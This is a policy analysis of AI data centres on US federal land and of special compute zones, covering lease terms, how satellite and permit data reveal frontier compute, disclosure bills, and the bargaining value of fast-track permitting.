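In April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, the Department of Energy's *AI Infrastructure on DOE Lands Request for Information* identified 16 potential sites. On 24 July, the day after Trump's order, the department chose four of them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have a history of nuclear work, and several already had the power lines and space that a large data centre needs.

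The department invited bids for each site separately. Perkins Coie, a law firm, lists deadlines from 7 November 2025 for Idaho to 30 January 2026 for Paducah. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, reports in *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* that up to 100,000 acres were available for lease at the Idaho site.

By late 2026 the department had announced developers for two of the four sites. The biggest project was at a fifth site, the former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio.

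| Site | Planned data centre | Developer | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 GW | SB Energy | Lease announced March 2026; most buildings planned on private land nearby |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW | Brookfield | Developer chosen July 2026; completion expected 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW | Amentum | Chosen July 2026 to negotiate a phased lease |
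| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None for now | None | Proposals turned down by August 2026 |

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a privately funded investment of more than $100 billion at Paducah. Brookfield will develop and operate the campus, and NextEra Energy will build 2 GW of gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of battery storage. At Savannah River, Amentum will use gas first and advanced nuclear power later, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

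Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department received proposals for the site but turned them down. Bidders were therefore not the only constraint. Ben Williams, a department spokesman, told Pounds that the department would focus on completing and signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. He gave no other reason and did not rule out data centres at Oak Ridge later.

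### Security terms in the bids and leases

According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the aims in the bidding documents for Idaho included "secure, scalable" infrastructure for training or inference, and support for the department's work in science, energy or national security. A security aim could influence which bidder wins, but it does not by itself oblige the winner to protect model weights.

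Oak Ridge had at least one firmer restriction, since tenants faced limits on foreign ownership, according to Sweetspot, a service that summarises government contracts. Biden's term on investors was similar but also covered funding for the models that a company ran on the site. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) attached a draft ground lease for one of the two Oak Ridge areas, so bidders there could see proposed terms before making an offer. The department then declined to lease the land.

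For Portsmouth, the Department of Energy (2026) published a fact sheet listing what SB Energy had promised:

- to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission infrastructure, built with the utility AEP Ohio
- to make surplus generation and transmission capacity available to the grid
- to pay for faster cleanup of the contaminated federal site
- to fund a $40 million community benefits agreement.

The project would also temporarily cut its electricity use, or supply backup power, in emergencies. Neither the fact sheet nor the Paducah announcement lists a duty to secure model weights, disclose training runs or allow evaluations. Neither document includes the lease, which could still contain such a duty. In August 2026, the department was still finishing the leases for both sites.

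### A federal project on private land

Portsmouth matters most for frontier AI. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) calls it a "frontier training AI data center". Forster's *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in August 2026 to lease about 8 GW of the campus, with the first 800 MW expected in 2028. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data centres and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing infrastructure there and will provide credit support for just over half of OpenAI's capacity.

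Most of the 17 buildings described in SB Energy's registration statement to the federal securities regulator will probably not be on federal land. The company expects a substantial majority of them to be outside the Energy Department's property. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026), which examined the statement, reports a total IT capacity of 8,024 MW, an average of 472 MW per building. The total is nearly ten times the IT power of the whole Abilene campus. Each building has its own lease with an OpenAI affiliate.

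SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a notice filed to get the company's permits coordinated, places the complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site. The company expected to need a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers because of construction's impact on the site, and wanted help with it. It requested no permitting support from the Energy Department and expected no federal financing for the data centres, although the gas plants have funding under a trade agreement with Japan.

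Officials and company executives held a groundbreaking ceremony in March 2026, and SB Energy planned to start construction in October. Later that month, Salley found that the public records did not establish that full-scale construction was under way or that every proposed facility had final approval.

If Biden's terms had still applied to this project, SB Energy, as owner and operator, would have had to sign the evaluation memorandum and provide the access through its leases with OpenAI. They would have covered only models with some connection to the buildings on federal land. OpenAI could have avoided the terms by keeping a sensitive model in one of the private buildings across the boundary, with the same kind of chips and the same operator.

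### Would the conditions have slowed building?

Trump's order prioritises fast construction by "easing Federal regulatory burdens". The trade publication Data Center Frontier welcomed it in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) as part of a move away from "regulation-heavy" projects. On this view, a developer facing extra duties would build more slowly or go to another country, in which case the United States would lose both the data centre and any influence over it.

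The argument is strongest on electricity. The developers at Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River all plan to use gas, at least at first, and the department's announcements for Portsmouth and Paducah mention no carbon capture. The developers would have had to change those plans substantially to meet Biden's requirement for clean power every hour. Finding 10 GW of new clean generation for a single campus within a few years would have been very hard.

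The cost argument for dropping the conditions is weaker for security and evaluations. A memorandum with the AI Safety Institute would have required staff time and some access to models, which is a small burden next to a $100 billion campus. Protecting weights against a capable foreign intelligence service could cost much more, and bidders would have had trouble estimating the expense because Biden's order left officials to set the standards later. But Trump could have dropped the clean power requirement and kept the duties on weights and evaluations. Trump's order revoked all of them.

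The dates allow a rough check on whether removing the conditions sped up the projects. Biden aimed to start construction by January 2026 and reach full operation by the end of 2027. Under Trump's terms, the department chose developers for Paducah and Savannah River only in July 2026, and Paducah's completion date is 2031. Something other than Biden's conditions was evidently delaying these projects. However, Biden's dates were only targets, and the projects might have taken even longer with more duties to negotiate.

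I expect few developers to go abroad to avoid conditions that apply only to federal land, because they can build on private land in the US instead.

SB Energy needed only to build just outside the Portsmouth site to avoid Biden's terms. This weakens the claim that the terms would have driven AI development overseas, but it also limits what they could have achieved. Duties that apply nationwide could more plausibly drive developers abroad.

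### What the government got instead

At Portsmouth, the Energy Department obtained money for cleanup and grid infrastructure, along with promises meant to protect other electricity customers. Critics of the revocation therefore go too far if they say the government gave up a bargaining position for nothing. Biden had similar concerns about cost, and in the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order* (2025) he promised that his plan would impose no new costs on American families. Both administrations thought access to federal land was valuable enough to ask for something in return.

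The criticism is fairer for the AI duties. Trump revoked them before the department had invited bids, so no company had to offer anything in return. If the department had included them in the solicitations, it would at least have learned which bidders objected and to which duties. It could then have traded a burdensome duty for a lighter one, such as giving notice of very large training runs.

How much the government lost depends on how well the duties would have worked. The evaluation memorandum was loosely worded, and an operator without control over its tenant might have delivered little. The security standards were stronger, since they explicitly covered model weights and would have carried penalties for failing to protect the hardware. Including them in a lease would have given the government a contractual claim against a negligent operator. It now has to rely on whatever other law or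 contract applies.

### Putting conditions into law

A president acting alone can revoke a predecessor's executive order, as Trump did, but repealing a statute takes an act of Congress. This is the main argument for writing security and evaluation duties into statute, particularly for data centres that will operate for decades.

SB Energy used a permitting programme that Congress created in a 2015 law known as FAST-41. The programme gives large infrastructure projects a coordinated timetable for federal permits, and it was still running in 2026, after three changes of president. Companies can plan around a programme like that more easily than around an order that may last six months.

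A statute could also settle what the departments may demand of lessees. Biden's lease terms applied only as far as existing legal authority permitted, and a lessee might have challenged a requirement to provide access to its models on the grounds that it had little to do with land. Trump's order relies on existing laws that let the Energy and Defense Departments make their land available. Congress could amend those laws to require certain terms in every lease for a frontier data centre, and to require the departments to publish them.

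Judging by Portsmouth, a law limited to federal land would be easy to avoid. Congress could instead attach the duties to a benefit that developers also want on private land, such as coordinated permits or federal finance. IFP's Special Compute Zones rest on a similar exchange. Such a law would apply to SB Energy's buildings on private land if the company still wanted the coordinated timetable, but it could avoid the duties by applying for its permits in the ordinary way.

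Congress is slow to correct statutes. A threshold of 100 MW could soon cover hundreds of ordinary data centres, and a detailed security standard could become obsolete before the first building opened. Legislators could reduce this problem by adopting a definition of a frontier data centre that, like Biden's, changes with the state of the art, and by leaving the technical standards to an agency. Leaving the standards to an agency would return some discretion to the administration of the day, which might set weak standards or fail to enforce them. A later Congress could also repeal the law.

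Leases offer a partial alternative that needs no new law. A duty in a signed lease would normally bind the company until the lease ended or both sides agreed to change it, whatever happened to the executive order behind it. A later administration could still choose not to enforce it. In July, the NNSA (2026), the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, selected Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, so at that point it could still ask for security standards or access for evaluators.

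## Do zones make frontier compute easier to see?

Zones have so far made frontier compute only slightly easier to see. A campus that draws hundreds of megawatts is visible from space whatever its legal status, and outsiders can usually estimate how much power its computers use within a factor of 1.4. They find it much harder to learn which company uses the chips, and almost impossible to learn what that company computes. A zone could help identify the user, because a developer has to submit documents to get favourable treatment from a government. But existing zones seldom require documents that would identify the user, and they probably hold less than 1% of the world's AI compute.

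### What outsiders can already learn

An overseer may want to know whether a site exists, how many chips it holds, who uses them and what they compute. The public evidence gets weaker in that order.

| Question | Satellite images | Permits and grid records | Chip purchase records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site exist? | Yes, if it is large | Usually, where authorities publish them | No |
| How many chips? | Rough estimate from the cooling equipment | Rough estimate from the power capacity | Likely type of chip, seldom the number at one site |
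| Who uses them? | No | The owner or builder, seldom the tenant | The buyer, who may not be the user |
| What do they compute? | No | No | No |

Large AI data centres are easy to recognise. Epoch AI looks for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation, a combination that distinguishes data centres from warehouses and factories. According to the treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and its power lines show up on satellite images that anyone can get.

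Images can suggest whether a site is running. In December 2025, analysts noticed snow in the fan openings of some chillers at Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre in northern China. Warm air from a working chiller would have melted it, so those units were probably switched off. The observation appears in a copy of Epoch AI's dataset that Globaia (2026) published.

Smaller data centres are harder to distinguish from other facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. Electricity records can expose a data centre that looks like an ordinary building, but only if the power company cooperates. The treaty proposal, which calls for strict monitoring, concedes that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check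 that nobody has turned it into a data centre.

Governments can get this kind of information without creating a zone. Epoch AI publishes its data, and the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a model that also uses satellite imagery, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### Estimating the number of chips

The cooling equipment outside a building shows roughly how much power the computers inside can use. Epoch AI built a model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. An analyst identifies the type of cooling unit in a satellite image and counts the units and their fans, and the model estimates how much heat each unit can remove. Multiplying that by the number of units, and allowing for heat from other equipment, gives the site's IT power.

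One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model's estimate of their combined capacity was 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

The match is usually less close. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as one calculated from a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Epoch AI more cautiously estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 800 MW, that range is about 570 to 1,120 MW.

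Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of chips. For important sites, Epoch AI therefore compares several kinds of evidence. Its six sources for Abilene gave estimates between 139 and 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW.

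To estimate the number of chips at a site from its power capacity, an analyst also has to know which chips it uses, and purchase records can help with this. Epoch AI estimates what each large company has bought and assumes the chips go into service about three months after the sale. It would assume, for example, that a Microsoft site opened by mid-2025 runs Nvidia's B200. The method can work without help from the host government. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses images, company statements and estimates of the chips available to put Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

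Smuggling makes purchase records less reliable. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. That range is too wide for an overseer to work out how many chips are in any one building.

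### Users and their work

Purchase records often don't identify the user, because most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. In the American part of the Stargate project, SoftBank will own the hardware at two sites and Oracle at the others, but Epoch AI expects all the sites to serve OpenAI.

OpenAI and its partners announced those arrangements, but researchers often have to guess who uses other sites. Globaia's copy of the dataset lists OpenAI as the user of two data centres run by the cloud company CoreWeave, in Georgia and Norway, but labels both entries "speculative". It lists no user for a Microsoft site in San Antonio or for a new Australian site with 18,400 of Nvidia's recent chips.

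Electricity use can show that the chips are busy, but not whether they are training a model or answering questions from users. To find that out, an overseer would need information from the companies, their staff or the hardware itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests whistleblower programmes, which don't depend on the size or appearance of the building.

### What a zone's paperwork adds

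Large sites are visible anyway, so a zone helps only if its paperwork contains something that images and ordinary permits lack. This happened in Atlanta, though with local investment support rather than a zone. The company now called SpaceXAI shares a building there with other tenants, so counting fans on the roof would not reveal its share. Its chip count is public anyway, at 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 older A100s. According to Globaia's copy of the dataset, Business Insider reported these figures from documents submitted to the Development Authority of Fulton County.

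The authority had good reason to ask about the AI hardware because it had approved a $700 million investment in it. British officials, by contrast, mostly need to know about power and buildings to award the benefits of an AI Growth Zone. A developer can meet the 500 MW criterion without naming a tenant or choosing a chip. Biden's order on federal land was the clearest exception among the schemes so far, because bidders would have described the frontier training they planned.

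Naming the owner in a zone's file would rarely reveal much. In the United States, Epoch AI often finds the owner, address, blueprints and number of buildings in air permit applications. The name would be more useful in countries where authorities do not put permits online.

The construction schedule is more valuable, because satellites cannot show a building before work on it begins. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* relies on a single high-resolution image of the Abu Dhabi campus, taken in November 2025, when two buildings were partly complete. Epoch AI expected both to open in December 2026, partly because of progress at a similar data centre in Ajman. It also forecast 1 GW by January 2028, assuming the developer would add eight more buildings, none of which was visible in the image. A government that allocates power to a zone in stages could have the actual schedule years before the buildings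 appear in satellite images.

Regular power data would show when a cluster starts up and how steadily it runs. Under Britain's Data Centre Covenant, strategic sites should report their energy use, but only once a year. CFG's *AI data centres in Europe* suggests, for environmental reasons, that operators in European zones could be required to disclose their hourly carbon emissions, as well as their water use and plans for reusing heat. If an operator calculates its emissions by multiplying its electricity use by the carbon intensity of the local grid, anyone who knows that intensity can work out the site's hourly electricity use. The proposed disclosures do not cover tenants or training runs.

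Developers may have no tenant yet when they apply, so a zone would have to require the tenant's name at lease signing and again whenever the tenant changes.

### When the file is wrong

The power plant for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 shows how far a site can diverge from its permit. The data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, but its gas plant is about 1.5 km away in Mississippi, so officials in different states deal with the building and its power. In March 2026 Mississippi issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines with equipment to remove nitrogen oxides, which are harmful pollutants. The company was slow to install the permanent turbines and kept using temporary ones. As of late July only 14 turbines on the site had the equipment, and by August the site had 69 turbines in total.

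Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, measured NOx emissions from the Colossus 2 power plant with a NASA satellite instrument. They averaged hourly observations over two-week periods and aligned them by wind direction so that a faint plume would stand out. They then corrected their estimates using seven power plants that monitor their own emissions, because the satellite method had underestimated emissions there. They estimate that after February 2026 the Colossus 2 plant emitted an average of 870 kg an hour, about 19 times (95% confidence interval 11 to 26) the 47 kg expected from the plant described in the permit.

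An official who relied on the permit would have misjudged both the number of turbines and their emissions. A file on chips or tenants could become outdated in the same way, so a zone would need a duty to keep it current and a way to check it. The satellite provided a check here only because the plant's emissions were so high. Gauld and colleagues say they could not have detected emissions at the expected level.

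Mississippi's environmental commission later obtained better records. An order it agreed with the company lists each turbine's type, capacity, emission controls and date of arrival. A regulator can therefore get an inventory of individual machines if it has clear legal authority over them. Planning and energy officials have no comparable authority over the chips in a data centre.

### Disclosure rules for every site

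Governments can also require disclosure from all large data centres, whether or not they are in a zone. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive already requires this of data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power, a thousandth of the British threshold for a zone. These data centres report the names of their owner and operator, installed power, energy and water use, reuse of waste heat, and data traffic every year. The Commission publishes totals but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. European officials should therefore know about nearly every AI data centre in the EU, but the reports do not cover who rents the chips or what the tenants compute.

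In the United States, Senator Mark Warner proposed a similar system in July 2026. His Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, S.5054, would cover every facility with a power demand of 25 MW or more, according to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). New sites would submit estimates at least 180 days before opening, and existing sites would first report within 180 days of enactment. Reports would then be due every year, and two federal agencies would publish them online.

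The reports would cover water, electricity, emissions, energy efficiency, backup power and any on-site generation. That would help Epoch AI and similar groups correct their estimates, particularly for data centres without visible fans. The reports would also cover sites like Colossus 2 that generate their own power and may not appear fully in grid records.

Companies could pay up to $50,000 a day for negligently failing to report, and up to $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to. At the higher rate, a year of not reporting would cost $36.5 million, about 0.1% of the estimated capital cost of the Abilene campus. A company with a strong reason for secrecy could afford that. The draft does not specify which federal body would collect the penalties, although states could choose to enforce the rules themselves.

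S.5054 would void confidentiality clauses that prevent a company from making the required disclosures. This would matter for utilities, water authorities and landlords, which often hold the relevant data. But the required disclosures do not include the tenant's name, so an agreement to keep it secret would remain valid.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill drafted by Representative McIver, would address secrecy more directly by barring developers from using non-disclosure agreements with government entities. Such an agreement can prevent one office from sharing information with the public, or perhaps even with another office that needs it. Developers would also have to announce a site's location, resource needs and environmental impact at least 180 days before committing to it. The bill defines an AI data centre partly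 by whether it supports training or inference, but developers would not have to say which of them they planned, or for whom.

In Warner's bill, the tax provisions come closest to requiring information about computation. They would deny a valuable tax deduction to many AI data centres without a green-building certificate. The bill defines an AI data centre as a site with at least one graphics processor where at least 20% of the facility is "used for developing or operating artificial intelligence". A company would have to decide whether its site met this definition, but the bill does not explain how to calculate the 20%, and it does not distinguish between training and running models.

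Warner's rules on models are in a separate bill, S.5061, under which developers would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release. They would provide the model weights and the software needed to run them. King & Spalding's summary of these materials lists no record of where the developer trained the model, so the government could receive a report on a data centre and a copy of a model trained there without learning that the two were connected.

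King & Spalding considered Warner's bills unlikely, as of 29 July 2026, to pass in their current form before the session ends. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and a senator would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed by then.

### How much compute is in the zones?

Roughly estimating the share of compute in zones requires a world total. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. In September the tracked sites had 13.9 million H100-equivalents on 13.3 GW of IT power, according to Globaia's copy of the data. A more recent Epoch AI summary gives 15.7 GW for 99 sites, which would be about 16.5 million H100-equivalents at the same ratio of compute to power. At 46% coverage, the world total would be about 36 million, with a range of 21 million to 55 million across the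 confidence interval.

Very little of that is in the zones:

| Zone or site | AI compute operating in late 2026 | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| EU acceleration zones | None, because the law has not passed | First zones perhaps in 2028 |
| US federal sites | None | First 800 MW at Portsmouth in 2028, in a project mostly on private land |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | None recorded on 18 November | 253,000 H100-equivalents, expected in December |
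| British AI Growth Zones | About 20,000 H100-equivalents, if one planned cluster arrived on time | Possible growth to 31,000 chips across several sites |

The British figure is a high estimate. RCR Wireless' *Nscale outlines major UK AI infra commitment with partners* reported a plan to install 8,000 chips in 2026 at sites including Cobalt Park, which is in an AI Growth Zone. The estimate assumes that all 8,000 go to the zone and that each matches 2.5 H100s, as Nvidia's B300 does in Epoch AI's data. Even so, they would make up less than 0.1% of the world total. Adding the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi would raise the share to about 0.8%.

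This calculation leaves out Saudi Arabia's cloud zone and any other AI clusters in the British zones. Another 100,000 H100-equivalents in those places would add only 0.3 percentage points. The share depends more on how a zone is defined. Many American campuses have local tax deals, and counting each such campus as a zone would raise the share considerably.

The distribution of compute between countries also limits how much of it zones can cover. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI. CFG cites roughly 5% for the EU, so even if every AI chip in the EU were in an acceleration zone, the zones would cover only about a twentieth of the world's AI compute.

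The share should grow. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have 2 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, about 4% of the compute Epoch expects by then across all the sites it tracks. Using zones to monitor frontier compute would therefore prepare a government for the late 2020s, but it would miss nearly all the compute behind today's models.

### Smaller sites and the growth of inference

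*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman et al., 2026) concludes that developers could spread training over smaller sites, but that this is more expensive, so governments should not base their rules on large sites alone.

Better chips also let smaller sites do more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and that performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. If that continued, the same compute would need about 32 MW after three years and 20 MW after four, which is below the threshold in S.5054. Frontier developers will want far more compute by then, but a model that is dangerous today would still be dangerous when a smaller site could train it.

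*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) goes further and argues that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the best models, because extra compute brings diminishing returns while better algorithms and cheaper chips help everyone. In the formula the paper uses, ten times as much compute removes only about 30% of the prediction error that more compute could remove. If the argument is right, overseeing large sites will become less important.

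However, the formula describes how well a model predicts human-written text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, and developers now rely heavily on such training. Their evidence on models of different sizes was also inconclusive. Their argument is a reason not to rely entirely on large sites, but it is too uncertain to justify ignoring those sites.

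The growing use of compute for inference is a more immediate problem. Each running copy of a finished model needs far fewer chips than a frontier training run, so a company can place copies in many ordinary data centres, and it has good commercial reasons to do so. CFG argues that Europe needs compute in many places partly to give users quick answers.

Developers can also get better results from the same model at inference, by having it produce many answers or reason for longer (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). Ansari gives illustrative figures rather than measured ones: a capability that would take 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10<sup>24</sup>, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in a model that does more work on each question. Ansari found that the European, British and former American thresholds all depend on training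 compute and impose no duties on inference.

A government watching only the largest campuses could therefore see where a company trained its model but miss much of the computation that makes the model capable in use. Monitoring large campuses would still be worthwhile, because they will also do a lot of inference. But the five largest sites in Epoch AI's summary together have 4.9 million H100-equivalents, about 14% of the estimated world total.

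Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An overseer with access to those five companies' records could track far more compute, including chips in data centres too small for any zone, than one with complete records of the five largest campuses.

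## How much bargaining power does a fast track give a government?

The companies that own most of the world's AI compute are unlikely to open their records to a government unless a law requires it or they get something in return, such as a fast track. A fast track could be worth billions of dollars to a developer whose chips are waiting for electricity, but it is worth far less to one that has not ordered chips, already has its permits or can build as quickly elsewhere. The government also has to ask for access to the records before it grants the fast track. In the North East of England, the UK government announced a zone six months after the data centres there had received planning permission.

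### The exchange that think tanks propose

IFP argues that AI companies can't solve the problem of model security individually. Protecting a model against the best state-backed hackers is expensive, and a company that pays for it alone risks falling behind its rivals. Each company therefore spends less on security than it might if it knew its rivals would spend more too. IFP calls this a market failure because the companies don't fully account for the public's interest in preventing theft.

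A fast track could change companies' incentives without any agreement between them. If a company that accepts strict security gets electricity a year sooner, the time it gains can make up for the cost of that security, and its rivals have a reason to accept the same terms. The fast track loses this effect if a rival can get electricity just as quickly without accepting them.

IFP's zones would be for clusters of at least 5 GW, about 50 times the size of the largest cluster when IFP made the proposal in early 2025. Much of what the government would offer depends on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president intervene in industry for national defence. The president could use it to lend money for power plants and speed up their permits. He could also order manufacturers to supply turbines and transformers to these projects before their other customers.

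In return, the builders, operators and users of the data centres would have to invest in defences against the most sophisticated attackers. The government would help by screening staff, running test attacks and tracking equipment shipments. IFP points out that federal money often comes with such conditions. Recipients of smart-grid grants in 2009 had to adopt cybersecurity plans, and the Commerce Department can reclaim subsidies from chipmakers that break their terms.

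IFP thought President Biden's order on federal land should have required stronger protection for models and less clean energy, and allowed natural gas. A government has to choose how to use its limited bargaining power, because a developer that must find gigawatts of new clean electricity has less money and patience for other duties.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) set out its version of fast-tracked zones in a response to the European Commission's consultation on the Cloud and AI Development Act. CFG wants most member states to set up at least one zone, with a single portal for all permits and a firm deadline for decisions. Its three security tiers range from standard protection for most commercial work to vetting by intelligence agencies for defence and other critical uses.

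| | IFP (United States) | CFG (European Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Clusters of at least 5 GW | 200 MW at first, 500 to 1,000 MW by 2030 |
| What developers get | Faster permits, finance for power plants, priority for scarce equipment | A permit within 180 days, approval by default after that, a pre-approved site |
| Security | Defences against the most sophisticated attackers | Three tiers, depending on how sensitive the work is |
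| Who has to comply | Builders, operators and users | Data centres in the zone |
| Energy | Any source, including gas | Progress towards carbon-free power in every hour |

IFP makes fast permitting conditional on security. In CFG's plan, security is closer to a specification for the site, because every zone would have to support the basic security tier and larger countries would have to support higher ones. CFG suggests the middle tier for training large models, but it would require the higher tiers only for uses on an EU list of critical uses, such as health data, elections and defence. Unless the Commission added frontier training to that list, a developer could get the 180-day permit with only basic protection for its models.

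Neither think tank's proposed duties include reporting on training runs or government testing of models. If either plan worked as intended, models would be harder to steal, but officials would not necessarily know more about them.

### What speed and cheap electricity are worth

The British electricity discount is fairly easy to value. At the Scottish rate of £24 per MWh, a 500 MW site running at full load would save about £105 million a year (500 MW × 8,760 hours × £24). The government's figure of up to £80 million would match a site running at about three quarters of that load, or one at full load with a discount of about £18 per MWh, which is roughly the average of the three regional rates.

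Speed is harder to value. IFP estimates that a data centre's capital cost is about $45,000 per H100 chip. If 100,000 of these chips draw 130 MW, a 500 MW site can power about 385,000 and would cost $17.3 billion. At the Abilene campus's cost per megawatt, the same site would cost about $13 billion, so the estimate is at least of the right order of magnitude.

In Epoch AI's cost model, about two thirds of that money goes on servers and networking. IFP assumes that chips last four years. On those figures, the site's equipment loses about $2.9 billion in value a year. A developer that already has its chips loses roughly that much by waiting a year for electricity, because newer chips make the idle ones less valuable.

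At $1.30 to the pound, the £105 million annual discount is worth about $137 million, which is about as much as this developer would gain by opening 17 days earlier.

A developer that has not ordered its chips loses much less from a delay, because it can buy newer ones later. Suppose its site would be worth 10% more than it cost, a gain of $1.7 billion, and the developer discounts future money at 10% a year. Opening a year late would cost it about $160 million, and opening five years late about $660 million. Those figures leave out customers lost to faster rivals, which could be the biggest loss for a frontier developer.

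A government would also need to know what strong security costs to judge whether these benefits could pay for it. CFG says only that costs rise substantially with each security tier, so the table shows the largest security bill each benefit could cover, as a share of the site's $17.3 billion capital cost.

| Benefit to a 500 MW site | Approximate value | Largest security bill it could cover |
|---|---|---|
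| £24/MWh discount for four years at full load | $550 million | 3% of capital cost |
| Opening one year earlier, chips already bought | $2.9 billion | 17% |
| Opening one year earlier, chips not yet ordered | $160 million | 1% |
| Opening five years earlier, chips not yet ordered | $660 million | 4% |

When a developer has chips and customers waiting, offering speed gives a government far more bargaining power than offering cheap electricity. This helps a government that cares mainly about frontier compute, since the leading AI companies are the most likely to have both. Speed is worth much less to a speculative developer. More than two fifths of Britain's planned data centre capacity has no announced tenant, so many British developers probably belong in the lower rows of the table.

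AI companies' spending also suggests that they care more about getting power than about its price. Microsoft agreed to buy the entire output of the restarted Three Mile Island nuclear plant for 20 years at above the market price. IFP considers the premium small compared with the other costs of a data centre. It estimates that electricity for an American site costs about 5% as much per year as the hardware and buildings, although it counts only the power used by the chips and their cooling.

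Electricity prices matter more in Britain. Clark and colleagues cite a finding by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that powering a data centre there costs four times as much as in the United States. IFP assumes an American price of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. At four times that price, a 500 MW site at full load would pay nearly $1.2 billion a year more in Britain. The largest discount would cover only about an eighth of the difference. For a developer with chips waiting, Britain would have to cut about four months of delay to make up for each year of higher bills, and only time saved beyond that could be traded for conditions. Developers that need a British site, perhaps to serve public bodies, would be easier to bargain with.

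### When a government can still refuse

A valuable benefit gives a government little bargaining power if developers can get it elsewhere, already have it, or know that officials will grant it anyway. Of the benefits Britain offers, grid capacity is the hardest to get elsewhere. Permission to connect can take years. Alexander reports at least 6 GW of planned or announced data centres in Scotland alone, and the government wants 6 GW of AI data centre capacity in the whole UK by 2030. Officials who allocate connections can therefore choose the developer that offers the best terms.

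Planning decisions are a weaker bargaining tool because a large data centre can use the national planning route without being in a zone. According to Travers Smith's *Planning Data Centres in the UK*, the examination typically takes six months and the decision comes within another three. The figures in Data Centre Review also gave little sign that zones speed up planning.

A quick permit is also of little use without electricity. IFP reports that a new transmission line in the United States takes ten years on average. A government that controls permits but not the grid can offer developers only a small part of the time they want to save.

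Ministers have also made it harder for the government to threaten to refuse developers. In November the growth minister said that data centres would go ahead as "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*). HM Treasury presents the 6 GW as necessary to protect the national interest. Developers can see that the government needs many of them to build. It can still credibly refuse one developer if another wants the same grid connection, but it can't refuse most of them without missing its target.

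### The North East zone

The government announced the North East zone in September 2025 and said it was set to attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned Out* (Spotlight on Corruption, 2026) is a British anti-corruption group's report on how ministers developed the zones. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), a blog post by an adviser to the report, summarises its findings on the North East. Ten large data centres there had received planning permission in March 2025, and no others were planned. The £20 billion was the government's estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, not money that investors had committed.

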